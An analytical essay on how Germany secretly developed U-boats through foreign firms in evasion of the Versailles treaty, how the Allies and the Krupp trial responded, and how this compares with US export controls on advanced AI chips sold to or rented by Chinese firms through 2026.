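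The trials also gave German crews practice that they could not get at home. In the summers of 1933 and 1934 the navy deliberately made *Vesikko*'s trials very long. Only the captain and the chief engineer in the trial crew had practical submarine experience. Serving officers took part in disguise, along with some petty officers and two young naval constructors who were to test the new German boats. Finnish submariners, who already had their own boats, could watch the training.

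The trials probably trained few men. *Vesikko*'s normal crew was 16, so even two summers of rotating crews could not have manned twelve submarines. They mostly trained commanders, engineers and instructors, and the school in Kiel trained the rest.

### The timetable, 1933–1936

The navy called its submarine school an anti-submarine school. Rössler dates it to 1933, but a contents list for a German naval history, published by Harvard Law School Library, gives 1932. Students could practise depth-keeping on a simulator and learn to run a complete set of engines for a 250-ton boat without going to sea. In autumn 1935 the British naval journalist Hector Bywater reported in *Germany's Fleet* that about 900 officers and ratings were training there.

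After Hitler took power in January 1933, the navy's secret budget grew greatly with the help of job-creation funds, as Schuessler (1937) explains in *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*. The outside officials who had helped manage secret spending lost that role.

From 1933 IvS and Igewit bought parts for U 1 to U 24. Igewit rented a large warehouse at Deutsche Werke, a shipyard in Kiel, and filled it with engines and equipment for twelve submarines. It also had the yard put up a closed shed where workers could assemble six boats at once, out of sight. *More Arming*, a press report of April 1935, described part of this fairly accurately. It reported that there were twelve boats of 250 tons, that their parts had been made over the winter, and that the order to start assembly had come a fortnight earlier. The stockpiling had begun well before that winter.

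The main dates then followed quickly:

- On 16 March 1935 Germany openly renounced the treaty's military limits.
- On 18 June Britain and Germany concluded the Anglo-German Naval Agreement.
- On 29 June the first U-boat entered service.
- On 27 September the navy commissioned its first flotilla, of six submarines, at Kiel, as United Press Association's *Germany's First Vessels Since the War* reported.
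- By 1 October twelve boats were in service with trained crews.
- On 7 March 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, eighteen were in service and seventeen had finished their trials.

The Krupp trial transcript at Harvard Law School Library misprints the last date as 7 March 1937. The Rhineland operation took place in 1936, which is the year given in the German text of the navy's history.

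The Anglo-German Naval Agreement let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. The normal limit for submarines was 45 per cent, with a right to claim equality later. Britain had accepted German submarines, although the other signatories of the Versailles treaty had not agreed to change it. Dominion's *U-boats Again* (1936), a newspaper caption to a picture of four U-boats at Kiel, noted that the treaty prohibited such vessels but the naval agreement provided for them. The US State Department's annotated treaty text records a further agreement in July 1937 between the two countries to exchange information on naval construction until the end of 1942.

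The first U-boat entered service only eleven days after the agreement, and the navy had been storing parts for about two years, so the agreement cannot explain how quickly Germany built U-boats in 1935. It did make the boats easier to acknowledge. Bywater reported that the last of the twelve had officially been "laid down" only in June, although its parts had existed for months.

### How much of the speed came from abroad?

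The navy's history claims that without Lohmann's support for IvS, Germany could not have created its new U-boat arm so quickly in 1935. Captain Schuessler, who compiled the history, had run the navy's budget department until 1934 and had wide powers over its secret funds, so he was partly praising his own work. The Krupp prosecutors repeated the claim because it strengthened their case. They quoted the navy's phrase "astonishing facts" and concluded that Hitler was deeply indebted to Krupp and IvS.

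The stored parts most directly explain how a submarine could enter service three and a half months after Germany renounced the treaty. In April 1935 the New Zealand Herald reported that a 250-ton boat took five months to build. The larger U 25 and U 26 took nine and ten months to assemble, even with parts prepared in advance. Without the stored parts, the yards would have had to order engines, batteries and periscopes first, which would probably have delayed the small boats by at least half a year.

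The navy could build up this store only because Allied inspection had ended. Naval inspectors in the Kiel yards would almost certainly have noticed engines for twelve submarines.

IvS contributed earlier, through tested designs and experienced staff. It had a large share in the Type I, because it designed E-1 and made the working drawings, but a smaller share in the Type II. Igewit produced the basic design of the Type II in Berlin. Deutsche Werke set up its own submarine design office in 1933–34, which made the yard independent of IvS and carried out the changes for U 7 to U 24.

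The home yards still relied on people from IvS. Rössler reports that when Germaniawerft set up a new submarine design office in October 1934, an engineer who had joined IvS in 1926 built it up with four colleagues, and more followed. At the end of that year, twelve IvS designers opened a branch in Bremen to prepare U 25 and U 26. They also helped with the Type VII and did early work on the larger Type IX. Keeping these engineers in practice may have helped the navy more than any single boat, since many of them would presumably have found other work in the 1920s without IvS.

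Foreign yards also let the German navy test submarines in public under another country's name, as it could in Spain and Finland. The shed in Kiel could hide a hull, but a submarine has to dive and fire torpedoes in open water during trials. Before March 1935, testing a German submarine in the Baltic off Kiel would have exposed the whole programme.

The time saved can only be estimated roughly. Without the boats built abroad and the stored parts, the navy would have started in March 1935 with only its wartime drawings and money. A new design might have taken six months to a year, and a first boat most of another year. If the navy had tested that boat before ordering more, its first series would have appeared in 1937. If it had risked building a series straight from the drawings, the first boats might have been ready in mid-1936. On these assumptions, the whole secret programme saved one to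 two years. The stored parts account for about half a year of that, and the tested designs and trained designers for most of the rest.

The work abroad would have saved less time if the navy had started at home in 1933, when it had a willing government and no inspectors. It could have designed a boat and even built the hull in secret, leaving only the sea trials until 1935. The history is right that the work abroad gave Germany a faster start, but "impossible" is too strong.

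### The U-boat fleet in September 1939

Germany began the Second World War with 57 U-boats. It had commissioned the first eighteen in a little over eight months, about two a month, but added only 39 over the next three and a half years, fewer than one a month. Commissioning slowed after the fast start of 1935 because the navy had used up its prepared parts and was also building large surface ships. The agreement with Britain also limited Germany to 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage until December 1938, when Germany claimed equality.

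At the slower pace, a delay of one year would have left Germany with about 46 boats in September 1939, and a delay of two years with about 35. Either delay would have been a real loss, but the navy could have made up some of it by building faster in 1938 and 1939.

Thirty of the 57 boats were small Type II submarines descended from *Vesikko*, useful in the North Sea and for training but poorly suited to long Atlantic patrols. Eighteen were Type VII, seven were Type IX and two were Type I. The secret programme had given Germany its fastest start in the boats least able to cut Britain's Atlantic trade. In October 1939, the naval staff gave a shortage of U-boats and long-range surface raiders as the first reason its campaign against British shipping was not yet decisive.

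## What other governments knew, and what they did about it, 1925–1948

In January 1930 General George Milne, chief of the British General Staff, reported that Germany was developing weapons through companies abroad. He described using foreign firms to evade Germany's War Material Law as "accepted policy", though mainly for experiments in design. He had information on German military manufacturing in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, summarises his report along with other military papers. There is no sign that any Allied government used this knowledge to stop the work.

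### What the Allies could see

Milne listed eight kinds of treaty violation, and some of his evidence was easy to get. The German Defence Ministry's telephone directory had a section for the "Generalstab" (general staff), which the treaty had abolished. Travellers described the military training of patriotic associations. He also knew that a Swedish firm was building three-man armoured vehicles for the German army.

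Milne was writing about the German army, so it is less clear what London knew about submarines. His Dutch information may have concerned IvS, but German companies had other arms interests in the Netherlands. The submarines themselves were not secret, though the Reichsmarine's funding was much better hidden. Dutch newspapers wrote about the Turkish boats in June 1927, and the Communist deputy Ernst Schneller spoke in the Reichstag the next year about submarine construction in Spain.

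According to Arming All Sides, Vickers told the British government in September 1926 about the purchase of Krupp's clock fuze design. The officials it told were handling an old royalty dispute and probably did not see the purchase as a disarmament matter.

Allied inspectors had some success at Krupp's works in Essen. The firm's artillery department complained of the inspectors' "widespread network of spies and denunciators", in a history quoted in the trial transcript at Harvard Law School Library. Krupp had to dismiss a senior works official who had switched a barrel's number to save a good gun barrel from destruction.

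The naval commission seems to have missed IvS. The bureau's designers worked in Kiel for more than two years while Allied officers had the right to enter the shipyards, and nobody closed the office. A few engineers drawing submarines for foreign customers were much easier to overlook than a gun or a hull. By 1930, however, the British had enough information to ask questions in The Hague and Helsinki, and they seem to have decided not to.

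### Why the Allies did not act

After the military inspectors left Germany in 1927, complaints went to the Conference of Ambassadors, a body of Allied diplomats in Paris that supervised the treaty. Many came from a military committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch. In January 1929 the committee complained about Rohrbach, a German aircraft maker whose catalogue advertised military aircraft. Rohrbach planned to build them at its branch in Copenhagen. Foch considered this a violation because a German firm, subject to German law, was doing the work.

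Foch's argument relied on nationality, while most of the treaty's manufacturing rules applied to places in Germany. The argument was stronger for a branch, which is legally part of its parent company, than it would have been for IvS, a separate Dutch company. The committee's complaint the following month had a firmer basis in Article 179. The complaint named dozens of German officers serving in South American armies, although many had become citizens of those countries or of Danzig.

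The Allies could not agree on what to do with such complaints. When Foch objected to the use of seaplanes in German naval manoeuvres in 1928, the British refused to sign a protest. They argued that Germany had legally met its obligations once the last two disputed issues were settled in 1927, so any new complaint belonged to the League of Nations Council under Article 213. Burns and Urquidi found only one Foch complaint for 1930, about police barracks, and the Conference dissolved in 1931. The British position had some legal basis, but the Council never opened an investigation in Germany.

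Britain also had political reasons for restraint. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925, raising hopes for peace that lasted until 1933. A public dispute over a design office in The Hague would have put better relations at risk. The Allies also had no right to inspect the office, and it was doubtful that the Treaty of Versailles covered it.

Some British officers had come to think that the restrictions were unwise. Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, the military attaché in Berlin, reported in early 1932 that Germany was making war material abroad and still working with the Soviet army. He thought it unfair to exaggerate the danger, and short-sighted to insist forever on "galling limitations" from an earlier time. But he also warned that Germany was testing new weapons and organising their manufacture, and wrote that the danger, though not imminent, was "throwing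 its shadow ahead".

Later research supports the British view that the German army was still weak. The historian F. L. Carsten found that in 1931 it had only six medium and four light tanks in operation. In March 1933 the army command reported that it had enough ammunition for only 14 days of war with Poland. But counts of tanks and shells were a poor measure of the main products of the work abroad, which were tested designs and experienced designers. Milne partly recognised this. He thought the German leaders were laying foundations for a large expansion later, but still concluded that their army did not threaten the peace of Europe.

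### What the host governments knew

The Dutch, Finnish, Spanish and Swedish governments knew that Germans were doing military work in their countries, because each had dealt with the companies or naval officers involved. It is less certain that they knew who was paying. Leaving Germany out of the agreement suited both sides, and Finnish officials may not have known that the Reichsmarine was funding *Vesikko*. But German officers ran the trials, so the officials could hardly have believed that the project was purely commercial.

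These governments also had good reasons to let the work continue. It brought export orders, modern submarines and a stronger Swedish gunmaker, and Spain hoped to gain a submarine industry at little cost. If they had stopped the work, they would have given up these benefits to help the Allies enforce a treaty that the Allies themselves were neglecting to enforce.

### The Nye Committee

In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Gerald P. Nye of North Dakota to investigate the munitions industry. That September it examined letters from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder. A press report, *Sale of Armaments*, describes Electric Boat's agreements with Vickers and with leading shipbuilders in countries including Japan, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Germany. IvS was therefore selling designs in a business where such agreements were common.

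Documents before the committee also included allegations that German firms had set up munitions businesses in the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and other small countries. On 10 September a Dutch newspaper discussed IvS in an article about the inquiry. The general method of evasion was therefore public knowledge nine months before the first new U-boat entered service.

The Nye Committee (1936) reported no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and said some had opposed almost all such proposals. It also accused companies of violating controls whenever governments introduced them. In one example, an Electric Boat vice-president wrote regretfully to a Vickers-Armstrongs manager after Peru and Chile, which the two firms supplied, settled a dispute peacefully. Such letters are good evidence of what arms sellers wanted, but they do not show that the sellers changed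 what governments did.

The historian David Shorten argues in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that the committee focused mainly on the arms industry's part in South American wars and in rearming Germany against the terms of Versailles. The committee is better known for criticizing how the United States entered the First World War.

Press Association's *Munition Makers* reported in April 1936 that four members of the committee, including Nye, wanted the government to take over the munitions industry, while three preferred stricter supervision. Congress had already chosen supervision. The State Department's *Cooperation with the Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry* lists papers from early 1935 in which Nye, President Roosevelt and the State Department discussed neutrality and the arms traffic. The resulting law of 31 August 1935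 required arms manufacturers and traders to register and created a board to oversee export licences. It dealt mainly with shipments of arms, so it probably had little effect on an agreement to share submarine designs with a foreign shipyard.

### The Royal Commission

According to The National Archives, Britain's Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms began work in February 1935 under Sir John Eldon Bankes, a retired judge. Its main task was to consider whether the state should take over the arms industry. A takeover would have put Vickers under state ownership without affecting what German engineers could do in The Hague.

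Two former ministers of munitions, David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, argued for a state monopoly. According to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), Lloyd George told the commission that rearmament doubled the value of an arms company's shares and disarmament halved it. Another witness controversially included Bankes himself in a list of people on the boards of arms firms.

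The commission rejected a state monopoly in its report of autumn 1936. *The Times* had predicted this in an account carried by United Press Association's *British Findings*. It expected the commissioners to warn that nationalisation would bring arms into party politics, and to find no great abuse by private firms. The commissioners did want much stricter control. The Spectator (1936) noted their criticism of company chairmen who treated arms as an industry like any other. The historian David Anderson writes in *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry* that the report also condemned lax control of arms sales abroad and recommended sweeping changes.

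The British government was in no hurry to act on the report. In January 1937 the prime minister told Parliament that departments were still examining it (Hansard 1937). By then Britain was rearming and needed its private arms firms. Grant quotes Anderson's judgment that the controversy ended unresolved because the government had to protect rearmament from public criticism.

Neither inquiry could have done much about IvS or Bofors, because Germany had already started large-scale rearmament at home when they began.

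### The Krupp trial

In November 1947 twelve Krupp managers pleaded not guilty before an American military tribunal at Nuremberg. Gustav Krupp, who had made the main decisions of the 1920s, was too ill to stand trial, and his son Alfried was the leading defendant. *The Krupp Trial*, a law report of the case, lists four charges: crimes against peace, plunder, forced labour, and a conspiracy to commit crimes against peace. Crimes against peace meant planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression.

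On 8 December the prosecutors used IvS and Bofors to argue that Krupp had been preparing for war long before Hitler took power. Because they expected some listeners to dismiss a few submarines built abroad as unimportant, they quoted the German navy's praise for the foreign work. They also linked Bofors to a defendant, Karl Pfirsch, who had visited Sweden in connection with the arrangement.

The prosecutors needed to connect such work in the 1920s with the wars that began in 1939. They claimed that Gustav Krupp and his colleagues had formed a conspiracy in 1919 to keep the firm ready for a future government that would use force against its neighbours, and that managers who joined later, knowing this aim, shared the guilt. Under this theory, they did not have to prove that a defendant knew of Hitler's plans for any particular war. The theory would also have let them use Gustav Krupp's statements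 against the others.

The judges acquitted all the defendants of crimes against peace and conspiracy on 5 April 1948, before the defence had answered those charges. The judges followed the judgment in the earlier trial of the Nazi leaders, which had required proof that a defendant knew of a concrete plan for war. Hitler had revealed such plans at four secret meetings between 1937 and 1939. That tribunal had also acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, who helped finance rearmament, because it held that rearmament was not a crime in itself.

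The judges added that if the work of Albert Speer, the wartime armaments minister, did not amount to waging aggressive war, the work of Krupp's managers could not either. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the earlier tribunal had stressed that Speer took charge of arms production after the wars had begun. That reasoning hardly applies to people who had armed Germany beforehand.

The presiding judge, Hu C. Anderson, addressed the evasion of Versailles in a separate opinion. He thought the evidence proved beyond doubt that Gustav Krupp had planned to break the disarmament clauses and had deceived the Allied inspectors. He wrote that this was morally indefensible but "no crime per se" under the laws the tribunal applied. He reasoned that a company could not wage war on its own, and that an agreement made in 1919 was too remote from the invasions of 20 years later.

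Judge Anderson also thought Gustav Krupp's decision might have been a "calculated business risk", a bet that the treaty would not last. Once the firm could sell arms again, it sought orders from many governments and set prices high enough to recover its earlier losses. Anderson worried about treating preparation alone as a crime, and quoted a legal scholar who warned that such a rule could apply to anyone who strengthened a country's forces in peacetime, including the scientists then developing weapons for the victorious powers.

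The Allies' knowledge of German rearmament also counted against the prosecution. Judge Anderson concluded that the Allies had been fully aware of it, citing the Nye Committee, the diary of the American ambassador William Dodd, and testimony from J. H. Morgan, a British general who had served on the military control commission. He thought this knowledge was relevant to whether Krupp's managers had reason to expect prosecution, though it did not excuse a crime.

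Judge Wilkins, who wrote the third opinion, was more reluctant to acquit. In *Special Concurring Opinion of Judge Wilkins* (1948, Mazal Library text), he wrote that guilt required both participation and criminal intent, and that he was convinced the defendants knew the firm's basic policy when they reached their top positions. He agreed to acquit because Gustav Krupp had held overriding authority until 1943, and he gave the others the benefit of "a very slight doubt". The prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider, but the judges refused on 24 June, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Order of the Tribunal Acquitting the Defendants* (1948).

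On 31 July the tribunal sentenced eleven of the twelve men for other crimes. It convicted six of plundering occupied countries, and all eleven of using forced labour under inhuman conditions. The Krupp firm had sought out concentration camp prisoners and put some of them to work in a factory at Auschwitz. In Essen it kept 520 Jewish women and girls in a camp on one meal a day. Alfried Krupp received twelve years in prison, and the others received between nearly three years and twelve. Pfirsch, whose visit to Sweden had linked the defendants to Bofors, was the only one acquitted on all counts.

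### What the ruling means for company officers

The tribunal found that the evidence did not prove crimes against peace under the Allied occupation law it applied, which concerned the wars of 1939–45. It did not rule that Krupp's evasion was lawful. The judges also refused to exempt industrialists as a group. A manager who knew of a concrete plan for invasion and armed Germany to carry it out could still have been guilty.

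It would be very hard to convict a company officer on this basis just for evading an arms treaty. The Treaty of Versailles imposed duties on the German state and set no penalties for a director who ignored them. Evasion often starts long before any plan for war exists, and the people who start it may have died or retired by the time a court can act. The judges were unwilling to hold later managers responsible for an agreement their predecessors had made.

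Prosecution in German courts might have worked better in the 1920s, since much of the work done in Germany also broke German law. But the German government would have had to prosecute Krupp, and it was paying for the company's forbidden designs.

Judge Anderson noted that a special statute can make preparation a crime even when nobody carries out the later act. Treaty limits could therefore bind company officers personally if national laws made evasion an offence in advance. Such a law would need to cover work done through foreign companies, and a government would have to be willing to enforce it.

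### Comparing the four means

| Means | Where and when | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Germany, 1920–27 | Destroyed machinery and made forbidden work at home riskier | No access to neutral countries |
| Host-state ownership law | Sweden, 1935 | Ended Krupp's stake in Bofors | Came after Krupp had resumed arms work at home |
| Diplomatic protest | Conference of Ambassadors, until 1931 | Little effect on the work abroad | The Allies disagreed |
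| Prosecution | Nuremberg, 1947–48 | Put the evasion on public record | No conviction for the evasion |

Inspection did the most to limit arms production inside Germany, but it was not the only restraint. The historian Berenice Carroll, whose work Burns and Urquidi summarise, found that German rearmament did not increase significantly in the years after the inspectors left. She lists other deterrents, including German law, fear of damaging the country's foreign policy and the continuing risk of detection. Her evidence comes from the army and covers the period before 1933. Most of these restraints were no longer effective once Hitler was in power.

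Sweden's law shows that a host state could quickly remove a foreign owner if it wanted to. The Dutch government had the authority to pass a similar law but little reason to do so. Such a law might have forced the German yards to sell IvS, but as at Bofors, a ban on foreign owners alone would not have stopped the engineers' work.

The Allies probably gave up on protest too early. In 1927 and 1928 the German cabinet tried hard to keep the secret behind Lohmann's accounts out of the press and the courts, which suggests that it feared exposure. A joint British and French protest then, detailed enough to show that they knew about the navy's money, might have made the cabinet stop funding IvS. It would also have given the Dutch government a reason to investigate the company. But the Allies would have needed better naval intelligence than they appear to have had, and Britain would have had to accept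 a quarrel with Germany only two years after Locarno.

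## Chinese firms, overseas subsidiaries and American chip controls, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have still used these chips outside China, often in rented data centres, and much of this use was legal at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has changed its rules several times in response, most recently in November 2026.

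An export control is a rule requiring government permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to certain users. Unlike Germany, which signed the Treaty of Versailles, China never agreed to the American rules. The duty to get a licence mostly falls on whoever exports a controlled chip or passes it on abroad. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia breaks no promise its government has made, and the legal question is usually whether the supplier needed a licence.

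### Why the chips matter

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, through an enormous number of calculations. Chips designed by the American company Nvidia perform many of these calculations at once, and developers link thousands of these chips in a data centre. The US government's concern is military as well as commercial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses of models trained this way.

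A chip's location matters less than a gun's. The guns that Bofors tested in Sweden gave Krupp's designers experience but could not arm German troops. An engineer in Beijing, however, can use a chip in Malaysia almost as well as one in China by connecting to it over a network.

BIS has relied on all four bases of jurisdiction to control these chips:

| Rule | Basis | When a licence is needed | Position in early December 2026 |
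|---|---|---|---|
| China-wide requirement, October 2022 | Place | The chips are going to China | In force |
| Headquarters test | Nationality | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China | In force, restated in mid-2026 |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Ownership | Blacklisted firms own at least half of a foreign buyer | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Use | A data centre supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese firms | In force |
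| Five-country requirement, November 2026 | Place | The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | In force |

### Destination and headquarters

The first test was a chip's destination. A rule about shipments to China does not cover a chip that a Chinese company buys for a data centre in Singapore. A year after introducing the China-wide requirement, BIS kept it and extended the controls to more chips and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

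The headquarters test requires a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This group consists of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A sale to a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence. The test would be harder to apply to a joint venture like IvS, which had several German owners and no obvious single parent.

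In 2025 it became unclear how far the headquarters test still applied. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left doubt about which parts of the rule were still valid, including parts that restated earlier guidance.

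Officials later worried that Chinese companies had used this confusion to buy servers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, through subsidiaries outside China (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, June 2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS had issued guidance confirming that such sales needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a loophole. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026).

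The lawyers were probably right. In January 2026 BIS had published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that set a presumption of denial for buyers with a Chinese parent, even those outside China. That policy would make little sense if such buyers did not need licences.

The evidence that subsidiaries bought many chips in this period is weak. Stanciuc names Alibaba as a company that could have used the gap, but that does not show that it did. Any such purchases were lawful if the licence requirement had lapsed, which is disputed. If the requirement had only become obscure, the sellers broke the rules, perhaps without realising it.

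### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations to which controlled US goods may be sent only under licence. BIS created it in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and now uses it for many other security concerns. Until September 2025 a listing covered the named organisation and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed firm could therefore set up a new company abroad and keep buying until BIS listed that one too. IvS's Dutch registration would have worked just as well under this rule, because a listing of its German parent firms would not have covered it.

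In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that it had spent substantial effort listing affiliates one at a time, and that there was always a risk listed firms would create more. From 29 September 2025 the restrictions automatically covered any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. The shares of several listed owners were added together.

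A rule of this kind would have covered IvS if the German navy and the three shipyards had all been on the list, even though the navy held only 28 per cent. It would not have covered Bofors automatically, because Krupp held less than a third of the shares. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the rule, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), describes a significant minority stake as a "red flag" that exporters must look into. The bureau also kept the power to list a company below the ownership threshold by name.

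The Affiliates Rule probably added little to the controls on the most advanced AI chips, since the headquarters test already applied to most foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. It mattered more for other controlled goods and for joint ventures whose ultimate parent was outside China.

The rule had been in force for only six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). During the suspension the old standard applies again (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025), so a listed company's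 separate subsidiaries are free of the restrictions unless BIS names them.

The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. A few days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which postponed the rule's return until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce. Later in November, China said it would keep some of its controls on exports to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The two governments seem to be extending their concessions for short periods while they negotiate.

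### A Chinese subsidiary in California

The best-documented case of a subsidiary supplying Chinese firms is that of Aivres, a server maker in California that belongs to the Chinese group Inspur. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, but Aivres is not listed. *The New York Times* found that Aivres shipped technology worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, among them ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

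Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, summarises the investigation, in which reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. Its findings are therefore much stronger evidence than officials' worries about what subsidiaries might have bought. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with export rules.

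On the facts reported, this looks like use of a gap in the rules rather than smuggling. A sale by Nvidia to a company in California is not an export, and the customers in China could use the servers without importing them. Even the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted Aivres, because the rule excluded American companies owned by blacklisted firms, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule*. The exclusion may exist because US authorities can regulate American companies directly, but here it left a blacklisted group with an unrestricted American subsidiary.

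### Renting computing power

Before November 2026 it was generally legal to rent advanced chips to a Chinese company in a third country. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing cloud computing capacity, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to these opinions. When BIS issued them, before the current AI boom, few people would have expected companies to get around a chip embargo by renting data centres.

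The gap was well known by the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese firms used Nvidia chips abroad.

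Their review used two lists, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. One covered countries with black markets that smuggled restricted chips into China, and the other covered countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely, which was legal. Public debate often confuses these activities, and the accusation against Moonshot mixed the two. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. Kimi K3's scores show that Moonshot had a capable model, but not where the company trained it or whether anyone broke the law.

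Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, became the best-known case. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Megaspeed needed no special permission for this if the chips stayed in those data centres and it had no Chinese parent company.

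The other claim about Megaspeed is more serious and less certain. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Sending them there without a licence would be illegal, but the claim remains an allegation. The size of the deals does not help settle it, since a large rental business would also need many chips.

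### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the remote access rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule depends on how the chips are used and where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, so it applies even if the data centre's owner is Malaysian or American.

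The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or fewer of the newer chips. The companies that train the most capable models use many times that number.

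Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites. A customer could presumably still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected operators. This would help with running models but much less with training a large one, which requires chips that exchange data constantly.

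Data centres that already held the chips and served Chinese customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A data centre that later starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally.

The legal basis for this is open to challenge. BIS's powers concern the movement of goods, and Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether the agency could regulate cloud computing. The House had passed a bill to give it that authority, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. The new rule avoids part of the problem by requiring a licence for the chips rather than for their rental. That works well for new shipments but is less convincing when the chips have not moved and only the customer has changed. Morrison Foerster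 also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements "contestable".

Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. This exemption could matter a great deal because ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest social media and online shopping businesses. An operator may struggle to tell whether a customer is ranking videos or training a new model, particularly if the same chips can do both.

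BIS also brought back a destination test, which requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, but Aivres would need a licence to send servers to a Thai-owned data centre. The exemption does not cover the use test, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would apparently still need permission to supply ByteDance above the threshold.

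Another part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foreign factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. Stanciuc had reported fears that Chinese firms used the confusion of 2025 to have TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, make AI chips.

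BIS also put pressure on host states. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or Entity List designations for the foreign companies and individuals involved. The Allies made no comparable threat against the Netherlands over IvS. Malaysia and Singapore have a strong reason to cooperate because their data centres depend on American chips, but cooperating would lose them business from Chinese customers.

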